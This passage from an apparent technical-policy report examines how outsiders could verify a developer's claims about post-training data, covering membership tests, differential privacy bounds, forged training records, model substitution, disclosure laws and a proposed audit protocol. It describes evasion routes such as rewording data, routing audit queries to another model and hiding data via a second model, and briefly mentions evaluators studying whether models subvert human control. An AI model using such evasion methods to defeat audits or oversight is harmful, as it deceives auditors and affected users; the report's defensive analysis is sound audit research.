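| SAGE | 0.58 | 0.71 | 5.8% | 52.8 |
| Stricter rewriting | 0.53 | 0.60 | 2.4% | 49.3 |

Rewriting therefore reduced the best test's detections by two-thirds or more, with no apparent loss of usefulness. But the evidence on usefulness is weaker. Training on the original documents raised the score by only three points, so the measure might miss a real loss of knowledge. Two of the three graders had also produced some of the rewritten texts, and may have scored answers in their own style higher. Ertan and colleagues suggest instead that varied wording helps a model learn the content.

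Rewriting did not remove every trace. When the team trained all the model's parameters instead of using LoRA, the tests still had AUCs of 0.7 to 0.8. Ertan and colleagues reply that rewriting shifts the scores, so a judge can't know where to set the threshold. This is a strong objection to verdicts on single documents, but they did not study tests of whole datasets. An AUC of 0.58 means a gap of about 0.29 standard deviations between the two groups. With 5,000 rewritten dialogues and 5,000 comparable held-out ones, that would give *z* ≈ 14, which is very strong evidence if the held-out set is sound. The stricter rewriting might defeat even this test, because it reduced the tests' average AUC to 0.53, close to the 0.51 that a classifier got from the documents' words without querying the model.

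### Whether rewritten data counts as use

If a developer trained only on reworded versions of the customer-service dialogues, the claim "We did not fine-tune on these dialogues" would be true of the exact text, even though the developer used the dialogues to make its training data. A broader claim, such as Apple's statement that it does not use user interactions, would be false if Apple had trained on reworded chats.

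Ertan and colleagues argue that a copyright audit has to cover texts with the same meaning as the original, because copyright protects more than exact copies. But it generally doesn't protect facts, so the more thoroughly a developer rewrites a text, the better its argument that it trained the model on nothing protected. The developer still had to copy the original in order to rewrite it.

A test that ignored wording altogether would also lead to more false accusations. Two delivery companies' dialogues about lost parcels mean much the same thing, so a model trained on one company's data could test positive for the other's. It is better to ask the developer for a precise statement, such as "we used neither these dialogues nor any text derived from them". Checking that statement properly would require the developer's data-processing records.

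### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one training example can affect the finished model. Developers usually achieve it by capping each example's influence on an update and adding random noise. Gao and Yang (2026), in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, give the standard definition. A training procedure *A* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one entry and any set *S* of possible results,

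$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta$$

A smaller ε means more privacy, and δ is a very small allowance for failure.

Now let *D* contain the disputed example and *D*′ leave it out, and let *S* be all the models on which a membership test would report a hit. The left-hand probability is then the test's true positive rate, and the one on the right is its false positive rate:

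$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \text{FPR} + \delta$$

The limit set by differential privacy holds for any test, even one with the model's weights and unlimited computing power. With ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 and a false positive rate of 1%, a test can catch at most 2.718 × 0.01 + 0.00001, or about 2.7%, of training examples. A positive result could raise a 5% prior probability that an example was in the training data to only about 12.5%. At the same false positive rate, the limit is about 55% with ε = 4, and with ε = 8 the formula gives more than 100%, so it sets no limit.

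The guarantee covers one entry at a time. For *k* entries, *e*^ε becomes *e*^(*k*ε), which is about 22,000 for ten entries with ε = 1. Protecting each dialogue separately therefore gives almost no guarantee against a test that pools 5,000 of them. To guarantee protection against that test, the developer would have to treat all the dialogues as one entry, which would require far more noise.

Gao and Yang also measured how well private training hides preference data. They fine-tuned three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on preference pairs and applied PREMIA, the test that compares how training changed the probabilities of the two answers. Without privacy protection, its AUC was 0.65 to 0.74. With private fine-tuning at ε = 4, it was still 0.62 to 0.70, and they conclude that the method "does not sufficiently mitigate" such attacks. This doesn't contradict the guarantee. If δ is negligible,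 the highest AUC that the definition allows is

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1 + e^{\varepsilon}}$$

which is 0.98 for ε = 4. To guarantee an AUC no higher than 0.62, ε would have to be about 0.5.

The paper's own method, DPPrefSyn, lowered the AUC to between 0.50 and 0.51. It learns reward models from the private pairs and uses those models to rank newly generated answers to public prompts, so the final model never trains on the private text. The AUC was just as low without added noise, which suggests that replacing the text caused most of the drop. An auditor might therefore find no trace of the original pairs even though the developer had used the annotators' judgments.

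A change in the data mixture can also make a model look more private than it is. Yang, Liu and Li (2026), in *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization*, added artificial pairs that reward a model for not revealing private identifiers, and PREMIA's overall AUC fell from 0.80 to about 0.6. But with the most pairs added, the AUC was still 0.81 on both the original helpfulness data and the original harmlessness data. The overall AUC fell at least partly because the test now included the new pairs, which PREMIA could hardly detect. The groups were small, with at most 55 training pairs of each kind, but the example shows why a judge should ask for results on the disputed kind of data alone.

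### The wrong model, or data of unknown origin

A sound test is useless if the auditor runs it on the wrong model. A developer might provide a version from before the disputed fine-tuning, or update its service between the claim and the audit. Cai and colleagues describe how a dishonest provider could recognise likely audit questions and send them to a different model.

Text alone often can't reveal that a service has substituted a different model. In one experiment, a compressed version of the advertised model wrote 20% of the replies, and a statistical comparison of the texts flagged the service about 5% of the time, the same as its false positive rate. Token probabilities gave a stronger signal, but even honest services running the same model can give different results. Cai and colleagues put 100 questions to commercial services and to local copies of two open models, with random sampling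 turned off, and never got exactly the same outputs from both.

*API-TAIL* (2026) counts many legitimate ways of running a model as honest. It requires a false positive rate of at most 10% for every honest provider in its evaluation, not just on average. The verdict must also stay the same in at least 16 of 20 repetitions with new calibration samples.

Cai and colleagues consider secure hardware the most robust remedy. A protected part of the processor can certify which weights produced an answer, and in their test this reduced total output speed by less than 3% under heavy use. The auditor has to trust the hardware's manufacturer, and the provider has to agree to use it. The certificate identifies the weights but not the data used to train them.

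The developer may not know where its data came from either. If a vendor resells the customer-service dialogues under another name, a developer that buys them could deny in good faith that it used them. If the developer claims only that it did not knowingly use them, outputs can't test that claim. Even the purchase contracts and delivered files may not establish where the data came from, because the vendor's own suppliers may have misled the vendor.

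### Training records made to fit

A developer accused on the strength of a membership test may produce a training record that doesn't contain the disputed example. Such a record lists the model's parameters at each step and the batch of examples used to update them. A verifier repeats each step and accepts it if

$$\left\lVert \theta_{t+1} - g(\theta_t, B_t) \right\rVert \le \tau$$

where θₜ stands for the parameters before step *t*, *B*ₜ for the recorded batch, *g* for the training update and τ for a small tolerance. The tolerance is necessary because computers round numbers slightly differently each time.

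In *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023) showed how a dishonest developer could exploit this tolerance. They replaced every batch containing the disputed example with another batch that changed the model in nearly the same way. For small image classifiers, they could produce an alternative record for at least 98.8% of the training examples in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10. They argue that such a record raises reasonable doubt about a positive membership test.

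Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, reply that the tolerance was too generous. When they replaced a whole batch, the mismatch was usually at least 10,000 times the largest error from honest recomputation. With bfloat16, a less precise number format, it was still about 100 times that error. A verifier who knows the normal size of rounding errors would reject these records.

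Replacing only one example in a large batch was harder to catch. With bfloat16, the mismatch was sometimes no larger than an honest error, though the forger would have to succeed every time the example appeared in training. The safety margin may not hold for large language models, because their developers commonly use bfloat16 and the largest model in the study had fewer than 6 million parameters. Suliman and colleagues also found that changing the graphics processor could make honest errors 10 to 100 times larger, enough for a verifier with a very strict tolerance to reject a genuine record.

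Forging works least well on unusual examples, which tend to leave the clearest traces for membership tests to detect. Kong and colleagues could not produce valid records for such examples. Suliman and colleagues found that mismatches grew quickly as they replaced more of a batch, so 5,000 dialogues should be harder to explain away than one. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) concludes that, under its assumptions, randomly chosen data has almost no chance of reproducing a training step. If a verifier found two different datasets that both closely fitted a record, the match would probably not be a coincidence.

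A developer that knows the audit questions beforehand can tailor its model or data to pass, so it should commit to both before seeing the questions, for instance by depositing a cryptographic fingerprint of the files. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) examined nine earlier schemes for certifying models and found that most either didn't specify when the developer would see the audit data or assumed that the developer's data or model could be trusted. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes choosing training batches with publicly verifiable random numbers so that the developer can't assemble convenient batches later.

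### Accusers who choose their evidence

A dishonest accuser can also manipulate a test. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied tests meant to show that one model was stolen from another, and found that an accuser could design inputs that make independent models appear stolen. *FIT-Print* (2025) reports similar attacks, in which someone registers a misleading fingerprint and then claims ownership of models that others register later. These tests concern model ownership, but the same danger exists whenever the accuser alone picks the evidence.

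Most selective accusations need only ordinary false positives. Suppose a test has a 1% false positive rate and the developer never trained on the 5,000 dialogues. The test would flag about 50 of them anyway. An accuser could show a judge only those 50, so the judge needs to see the scores for all 5,000.

Searching for a teacher creates the same problem. With ten candidate teachers, four sets of prompts and three scores, an accuser can make 120 comparisons. At a 5% false positive rate, six would produce a false match on average. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons, so a comparison counts as a match only if its *p*-value is below 0.05/120, or about 0.0004. This works even if the comparisons are correlated. A test that ranks a planted number among 1,000 possibilities couldn't meet this standard, because its lowest possible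 *p*-value is 0.001.

The correction works only if the accuser counts every comparison, including unreported ones. An accuser should therefore deposit the prompts, candidates, score, threshold and stopping rule with a third party before querying the model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) evaluated a test for model substitution with similar discipline, using fixed questions and a decision rule chosen in advance. An accuser who has already explored the model's answers can choose a single hypothesis and test it on data they have not yet examined.

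Someone else should then repeat the test, ideally without knowing which models are suspects and which are innocent comparisons. The repetition should cover the code as well as the statistics. When Ertan and colleagues tried to reproduce SOFT, an earlier method of hiding training data by rewording it, they found errors in how its public code saved and loaded the fine-tuned model. As a result, the code ran the membership tests on the model from before fine-tuning. The tests found almost nothing, so SOFT appeared to hide the data very well. With the errors corrected, SOFT still reduced detection, but by less than SAGE did.

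## What verification regimes could rest on output tests

The reliability a test needs depends on how people will use the result. A journalist, a regulator, a judge and a certifying body could all run the same test on the same model, but a wrong result would have different consequences for each of them.

### Four uses for a test

Public scrutiny is the least demanding use of output tests, and many existing tests are good enough for it. A researcher publishes a result, other people repeat the test, and the developer can reply. A false positive rate of 5% is tolerable if the researcher states it and doesn't call the result proof. Researchers can compare a model's habits with those of possible teacher models using text alone, and anyone can test whether a whole dataset was used if the model's weights are open.

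A regulator could use a test to decide whom to inspect. If it screened the models behind the 80 training summaries that AIAL found, and every summary was honest, a 5% false positive rate would lead it to inspect about four honest developers, who would lose some time but could clear themselves. Missed violations matter more, since a developer that expects to escape detection has little reason to be truthful. Dataset-level membership tests and style comparisons are nearly good enough for a regulator to use on a small company's fine-tune of an open model, though the membership tests usually require token probabilities. Both are much weaker for large assistants, and they reveal almost nothing about data that only a reward model learned from. The regulator should therefore also inspect some developers at random.

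Evidence in a dispute has to withstand an opponent who is looking for another explanation. A sensible standard would be a false positive rate of at most 0.1%, derived from a random draw such as the choice of a planted number or a watermark key. If the rate depends on comparison data that the accuser chose, the opponent can challenge that choice. The rank test meets this standard when the trace is strong enough, though a court might have to order the developer to provide the token probabilities.

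In certification, the worst error is a missed violation. Suppose one applicant in ten secretly used the forbidden data. A test that catches 60% of them and wrongly rejects 5% of honest applicants would leave 4.5% of certificates false. To bring this down to 1%, the test would have to catch about 91% of violators, even when they know the test and can reword their data or use it only in reinforcement learning. No output test comes close to that rate, so a certifier needs training records.

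### What the law requires in December 2026

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training, following a template that the European Commission released in July 2025. Summaries such as OpenAI's and Microsoft's state whether the developer used customers' interactions and model-generated data, so the requirement covers post-training. Providers must also keep technical documentation on where their data came from and how they selected it, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request.

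The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, request access to a model's API or source code, and order a provider to restrict a model or take it off the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could therefore get token probabilities that a provider withholds from everyone else. But according to the Act's preamble, the AI Office should monitor compliance without a "work-by-work assessment" of the training data for copyright, so routine membership tests on individual texts would go beyond what lawmakers intended.

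California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets. The law's definition of training includes fine-tuning. Developers must state what types of labels they used for labelled data, but not who applied them. Shen and colleagues describe how lobbying weakened the bill. An early version required "a description" of the data, and later amendments let developers give the number of data points as a general range.

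The first filings are mostly vague. OpenAI's filing mentions "information that our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate", from which an auditor cannot learn how many trainers there were or where they worked. Google posted one brief statement for all its generative services, from advertising to Gemini. Anthropic's filing is the most detailed of the three. xAI instead sued to block the law, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets and compels speech.

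Enforcement in California is also weaker. AB 2013 doesn't assign enforcement to any agency, so the state's attorney general would probably have to sue under a general unfair competition law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private plaintiffs must show that the failure to disclose cost them money. As Shen and colleagues point out, a developer might sensibly prefer this risk to an honest disclosure that invites a copyright or privacy suit.

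### Which disclosures anyone can check

Shen and colleagues argue that lawmakers often commit "three disclosure fallacies": they require disclosures that don't serve the stated goal, provide no real means of enforcing or verifying them, and assume that publishing them will change what developers do. The second fallacy matters most to an auditor. The next table draws on their comparison of disclosures with the means of checking them.

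| What a developer might disclose | Required by either law? | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the data includes personal or copyrighted material | Yes, in general terms | Too general to verify from the model; complaints may expose a false answer |
| Whether the developer bought or licensed the data | Yes, in California | Very little, unless a data owner complains |
| Whether it used a particular text | No | The model may reveal the text, but a failure to reveal it doesn't show that the text is absent |
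| Whether the training data overlaps with a benchmark | No | Large omissions sometimes show in the model's behaviour |
| Whether it used a competitor's outputs | In part, through questions about synthetic data | The competitor may be able to tell if it watermarked them |
| Who labelled the data, and for what pay | No | Nothing |

The third disclosure, an answer to "did you train on this text?", would best support a test. No current policy requires developers to answer that question.

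Food labels show that required disclosures can be unreliable when a government seldom checks them. In random samples from 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that 48% of products had inaccurate labels for vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture later stopped random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Claims about training data are harder to check than vitamin content, which a laboratory can measure. Shen and colleagues therefore advise against requiring unverifiable disclosures unless the law also sets up a way to check them.

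### Commitments made before training

A developer can make its claims easier to check by publishing a hash of its data before training. A hash is a short string that changes completely if the data changes at all. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes how to do this for a whole dataset with a Merkle tree. The developer hashes every document, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. Once it has published the root, the developer can't later pass off a different dataset as the original. If it mixes secret random numbers into the hashes, the root reveals nothing useful about the documents.

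With a million documents in the tree, the developer can prove that a given document is there by revealing about 20 hashes. If it sorted the documents by hash before building the tree, it can also prove that a document is absent by showing the two neighbouring hashes it would fall between. An inspector could use these proofs to check the developer's answers to membership queries. However, removing one comma from a document changes its hash, so the inspector also needs to search the text for near-copies.

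Someone who supplies data to a developer can hold part of it back. The owner of the 5,000 customer-service dialogues could choose 2,500 at random and deposit them with a third party before showing the rest to anyone. If a developer then trained on the shared half, and the trace were as strong as *WildTrace* found after SFT (an AUC of about 0.66), the halves would differ by about 20 standard errors. Even if the developer used only one shared dialogue in ten, *p* would be about 0.02. Because the split is random, topic, style and date can't explain the difference.

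This doesn't work for a developer's own customer chats. The developer receives every chat first, so it could keep a copy of the deposited half and train on both halves, leaving no difference between them to detect. Planted marks avoid this problem because the developer never receives the unused alternatives.

None of these commitments shows that the developer trained on the data it hashed, or that it used nothing else.

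### Proof of training data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, introduced the idea of a "proof of training data" to close this gap. It works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer hashes every example and combines the hashes into a seed. The seed determines the model's random starting weights and the order of the examples. The developer can leave out the last examples in this order, which gives a held-out set that nobody picked by hand.
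2. The developer trains the model and saves checkpoints at regular intervals.
3. The verifier receives the data, code and checkpoints, recomputes the seed, and checks the starting weights and the order.
4. For each segment between two checkpoints, the verifier takes about 1% of the examples and checks whether the model's loss on them fell more than its loss on held-out examples.
5. The verifier measures how far the weights moved in each segment, and retrains any segment that looks suspicious to see whether it leads to the same checkpoint.

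The seed is

$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \circ H(d_2) \circ \cdots \circ H(d_a) \circ s_{\text{rand}}\big)$$

where *H* is the hash function, *d*₁ to *d*ₐ are the examples, ∘ joins strings together, and *s*_rand is a short random number that lets the developer run several experiments on the same data. Changing one character in one example changes the seed, and with it the whole order. A developer who wanted to present a cleaner dataset afterwards would need one whose order happened to fit the checkpoints, and it could find one only by guessing. This blocks the forged records that worked against earlier schemes.

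The fourth step works because a model briefly overfits to the data it has just trained on. Its advantage on a segment's examples is largest at the next checkpoint and then fades. The verifier can also use this effect to estimate how much of the declared data the developer skipped. Skipped examples should behave like held-out ones, so about 10% of them should improve as little as the bottom tenth of held-out examples. If 6% of all declared examples improve that little, the developer skipped at most about 60% of the declared data. In an honest run, far fewer than 6% do.

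Choi and colleagues tried four attacks on GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, and named two more that their method would miss:

| Attack | Result |
|---|---|
| Joining the first half of one training run to the second half of another | Caught: the weights jump, and the model shows no memory of earlier segments |
| Inventing checkpoints between two real ones | Caught: the model hasn't memorised the declared data |
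| Skipping part of the declared data | Flagged, even when the developer skipped only 5%; retraining can confirm it |
| Adding 50% more data of the same kind, or 5% of another kind, to one segment | The memorisation test misses it, but the weights move too far and retraining confirms it |
| Adding a little data in a few segments | Not tested, but the method would miss it |
| Editing the weights slightly, for instance to insert a backdoor | Not tested, but the method would miss it |

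The new tests cost about 1.3% of the computing used for training, before the verifier retrains any segments.

The second-last attack matters most for exclusion claims. A developer that denies using customer chats could train on 5,000 of them and declare only its other data. The verifier can't test for memorisation of examples it doesn't know about, and 5,000 dialogues may barely change how far the weights move. Choi and colleagues say this is why their method can't yet detect copyright violations.

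The protocol doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because the seed has to come from data that exists before training starts, and in RLVR the model writes the attempts it learns from during training. A developer could still hash its prompts and checker in advance. That would help with a claim about prompts, such as Microsoft's about Copilot logs, but the developer could choose which attempts to keep. Supervised fine-tuning fits the protocol better, although training starts from a base model instead of random weights, so the proof covers only the data added since.

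### Signed records, cryptographic proofs and hardware

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, address hidden additions by recording every update. For each one, software on the developer's machines writes a signed entry with a hash of the batch and a compressed fingerprint of the weights before and after. It also replays a random 1% of the updates to check that the declared batch produces the recorded change. If each undeclared update has a 1% chance of being replayed, the chance that none is replayed is 37% for 100 undeclared updates and 5% for 300.

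Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, and the largest run took at most 1.19 times as long as usual. In their experiments, the new protocol could reliably detect added data, while the older one couldn't, as its inventors had warned. But the fast version assumes that a developer who controls the machines can't tamper with the recording program, which they protect by obscuring its code. The system also can't check a model that outsiders can reach only through an API.

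A zero-knowledge proof could replace this trust with a mathematical check that a statement is true, such as "this model came from the hashed dataset by this procedure", without revealing the dataset or the weights. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) reviews the early systems. zkDL can prove a training update in under a second, but for a network with only 10 million parameters. ZkAudit lets an auditor ask further questions about the committed data, and its costs range from $108 for a copyright audit to $8,456 for an audit of how the model would have turned out with different data. Balan and colleagues found no system that covered the whole process from raw data to the model's answers. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (June 2026) still describes such systems as prototypes.

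Fine-tuning may be more practical because it can leave most of the weights unchanged. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) report in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* that proving one LoRA step takes 17 to 31 seconds and checking the final proof takes less than 0.2 seconds. At that speed, proving 10,000 steps would take two to four days. These figures need independent confirmation, partly because the paper contains long passages about Wi-Fi sensing unrelated to its method.

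Another option is to have someone else run the training. In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) built a platform that itself trains a customer's model, hashes the data and signs the record. To prevent tampering, it doesn't let customers run their own code. So far it handles only simple models for tables and images. Few developers of large language models would accept such limits or hand over their data.

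Special hardware could eventually let outsiders verify training data while developers keep control of it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes chips that report which data a training run used without exposing it, but protecting the chips from physical tampering is still an open problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates cryptographic proof of training among the least mature of 20 mechanisms.

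In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) expect that developers could probably get around checks built into or attached to chips until research advances. They consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews closer to ready, though how well these work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The paper is about agreements between states, but the same reasoning applies to a company that conceals what it trained on.

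### What embedded evaluators can see

Several of these checks require outsiders to work inside the company, and AI companies began to allow some in during 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the nonprofit evaluator METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

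OpenAI followed in November with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert human control during training, testing and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own alignment evaluations work.

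These arrangements aren't audits of training data. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists their subjects as model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. METR's employee-like access at Anthropic might extend to some data records, but METR's published work is about risks from AI agents. An evaluator who studies how training affects a model's behaviour may well see some of the data, but would need a different mandate to check whether it included customers' chats.

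The access may also be narrower than the companies first suggested. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outsiders "employee level" access, but safety researchers complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the programme falls far short of that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, made the same criticism but welcomed the choice of assessors. By 4 December, Apollo had said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

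OpenAI agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, and the same term would be valuable in a data audit. If inspectors reported finding no customer chats, readers would need to know which datasets the inspectors could open.

### A protocol for "no customer chats were used"

Suppose a company runs a customer-support chatbot, is about to fine-tune its next model, and wants to claim that it used no customer chats. The methods above could be combined like this:

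1. The company and the auditor agree on the wording. For a named model, no customer's message, no reply to one and no text derived from either will enter supervised fine-tuning, preference training, the reward model or reinforcement learning.
2. The auditor opens ordinary customer accounts and holds 500 conversations. In each one, the auditor gets the chatbot to repeat a random nine-digit reference number. A regulator keeps a dated list of the numbers.
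3. The company deposits a Merkle root for each stage's data, and hashes of the base model and the training code. For reinforcement learning, it deposits the prompts and the checker in advance and hashes the model's attempts as they appear.
4. The company keeps a signed record of every update, and the auditor replays a random 5% of them.
5. On the company's premises, the auditor searches the committed data for the 500 numbers and for close matches to a random sample of real chats. A search for chats that took place after the company fixed its data shows how many matches arise by chance.
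6. The auditor ranks each planted number among random alternatives by the finished model's loss. The auditor also checks that the public service runs this model, for example with the method in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, where the company proves that each answer came from the model it committed to.
7. The auditor applies rules that both sides accepted at the start. A planted number in the data, or *p* < 0.001 in the rank test, refutes the claim. A failed replay or a refusal of access leaves it unsupported. If every check passes, the auditor certifies the claim and states how much chat data the checks could have missed.

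The output test contributes least. If the company trained on every chat, and this lowered the planted numbers' average rank from 0.50 to 0.45 (as a share of the number of candidates), the rank test would catch it about 78% of the time. If the company trained on one chat in twenty, the test would almost never catch it, and the auditor would need around 200,000 conversations to catch it 80% of the time. A search of the committed data would still find about 25 of the 500 planted numbers in that case. The output test is useful mainly because it doesn't depend on the company's honesty about its records.

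The replays cover data the company didn't declare. To hide 5,000 dialogues, the company would do best to pack them into as few updates as possible, which is 79 at 64 dialogues per update. Replaying 1% of all updates would have a 55% chance of catching at least one of those 79, and replaying 5% would have a 98% chance.

For a short fine-tuning run, the computing cost is modest, at about 5% for the replays plus whatever the recording software adds. Staff would probably cost more, since the auditor has to hold the conversations, work on site and understand the company's training code. A smaller company could leave out the signed record and the replays and get a weaker certificate, which would need to be labeled as not covering undeclared data.

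Customers might object that an audit meant to protect their chats lets the auditor read them. The auditor could reduce this problem by running the search on the company's computers and taking away only the number of matches, but would still have to read some of them to judge whether they were real. The company might object, as xAI does in California, that its choice of data is a trade secret. On-site inspection under a confidentiality agreement addresses this objection better than publication, provided that the auditor doesn't also work for competitors.

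The base model is a more serious gap. If the company had included customer chats in pretraining, every check on the fine-tuning data could still pass, and the rank test might not detect the chats. The claim would be true because it covers only post-training, but many customers would feel misled.

A determined company could also secretly train a second model on the chats and use it to write answers for the official dataset. Those answers would count as derived text, but they might contain none of the planted numbers and few close matches to real chats, and every replay would succeed. To rule this out, the auditor would need the same records for every model that wrote training data, including outside models whose developers may not keep them. Without those records, verifying the claim would depend partly on whether an employee who knew about the second model would report it.
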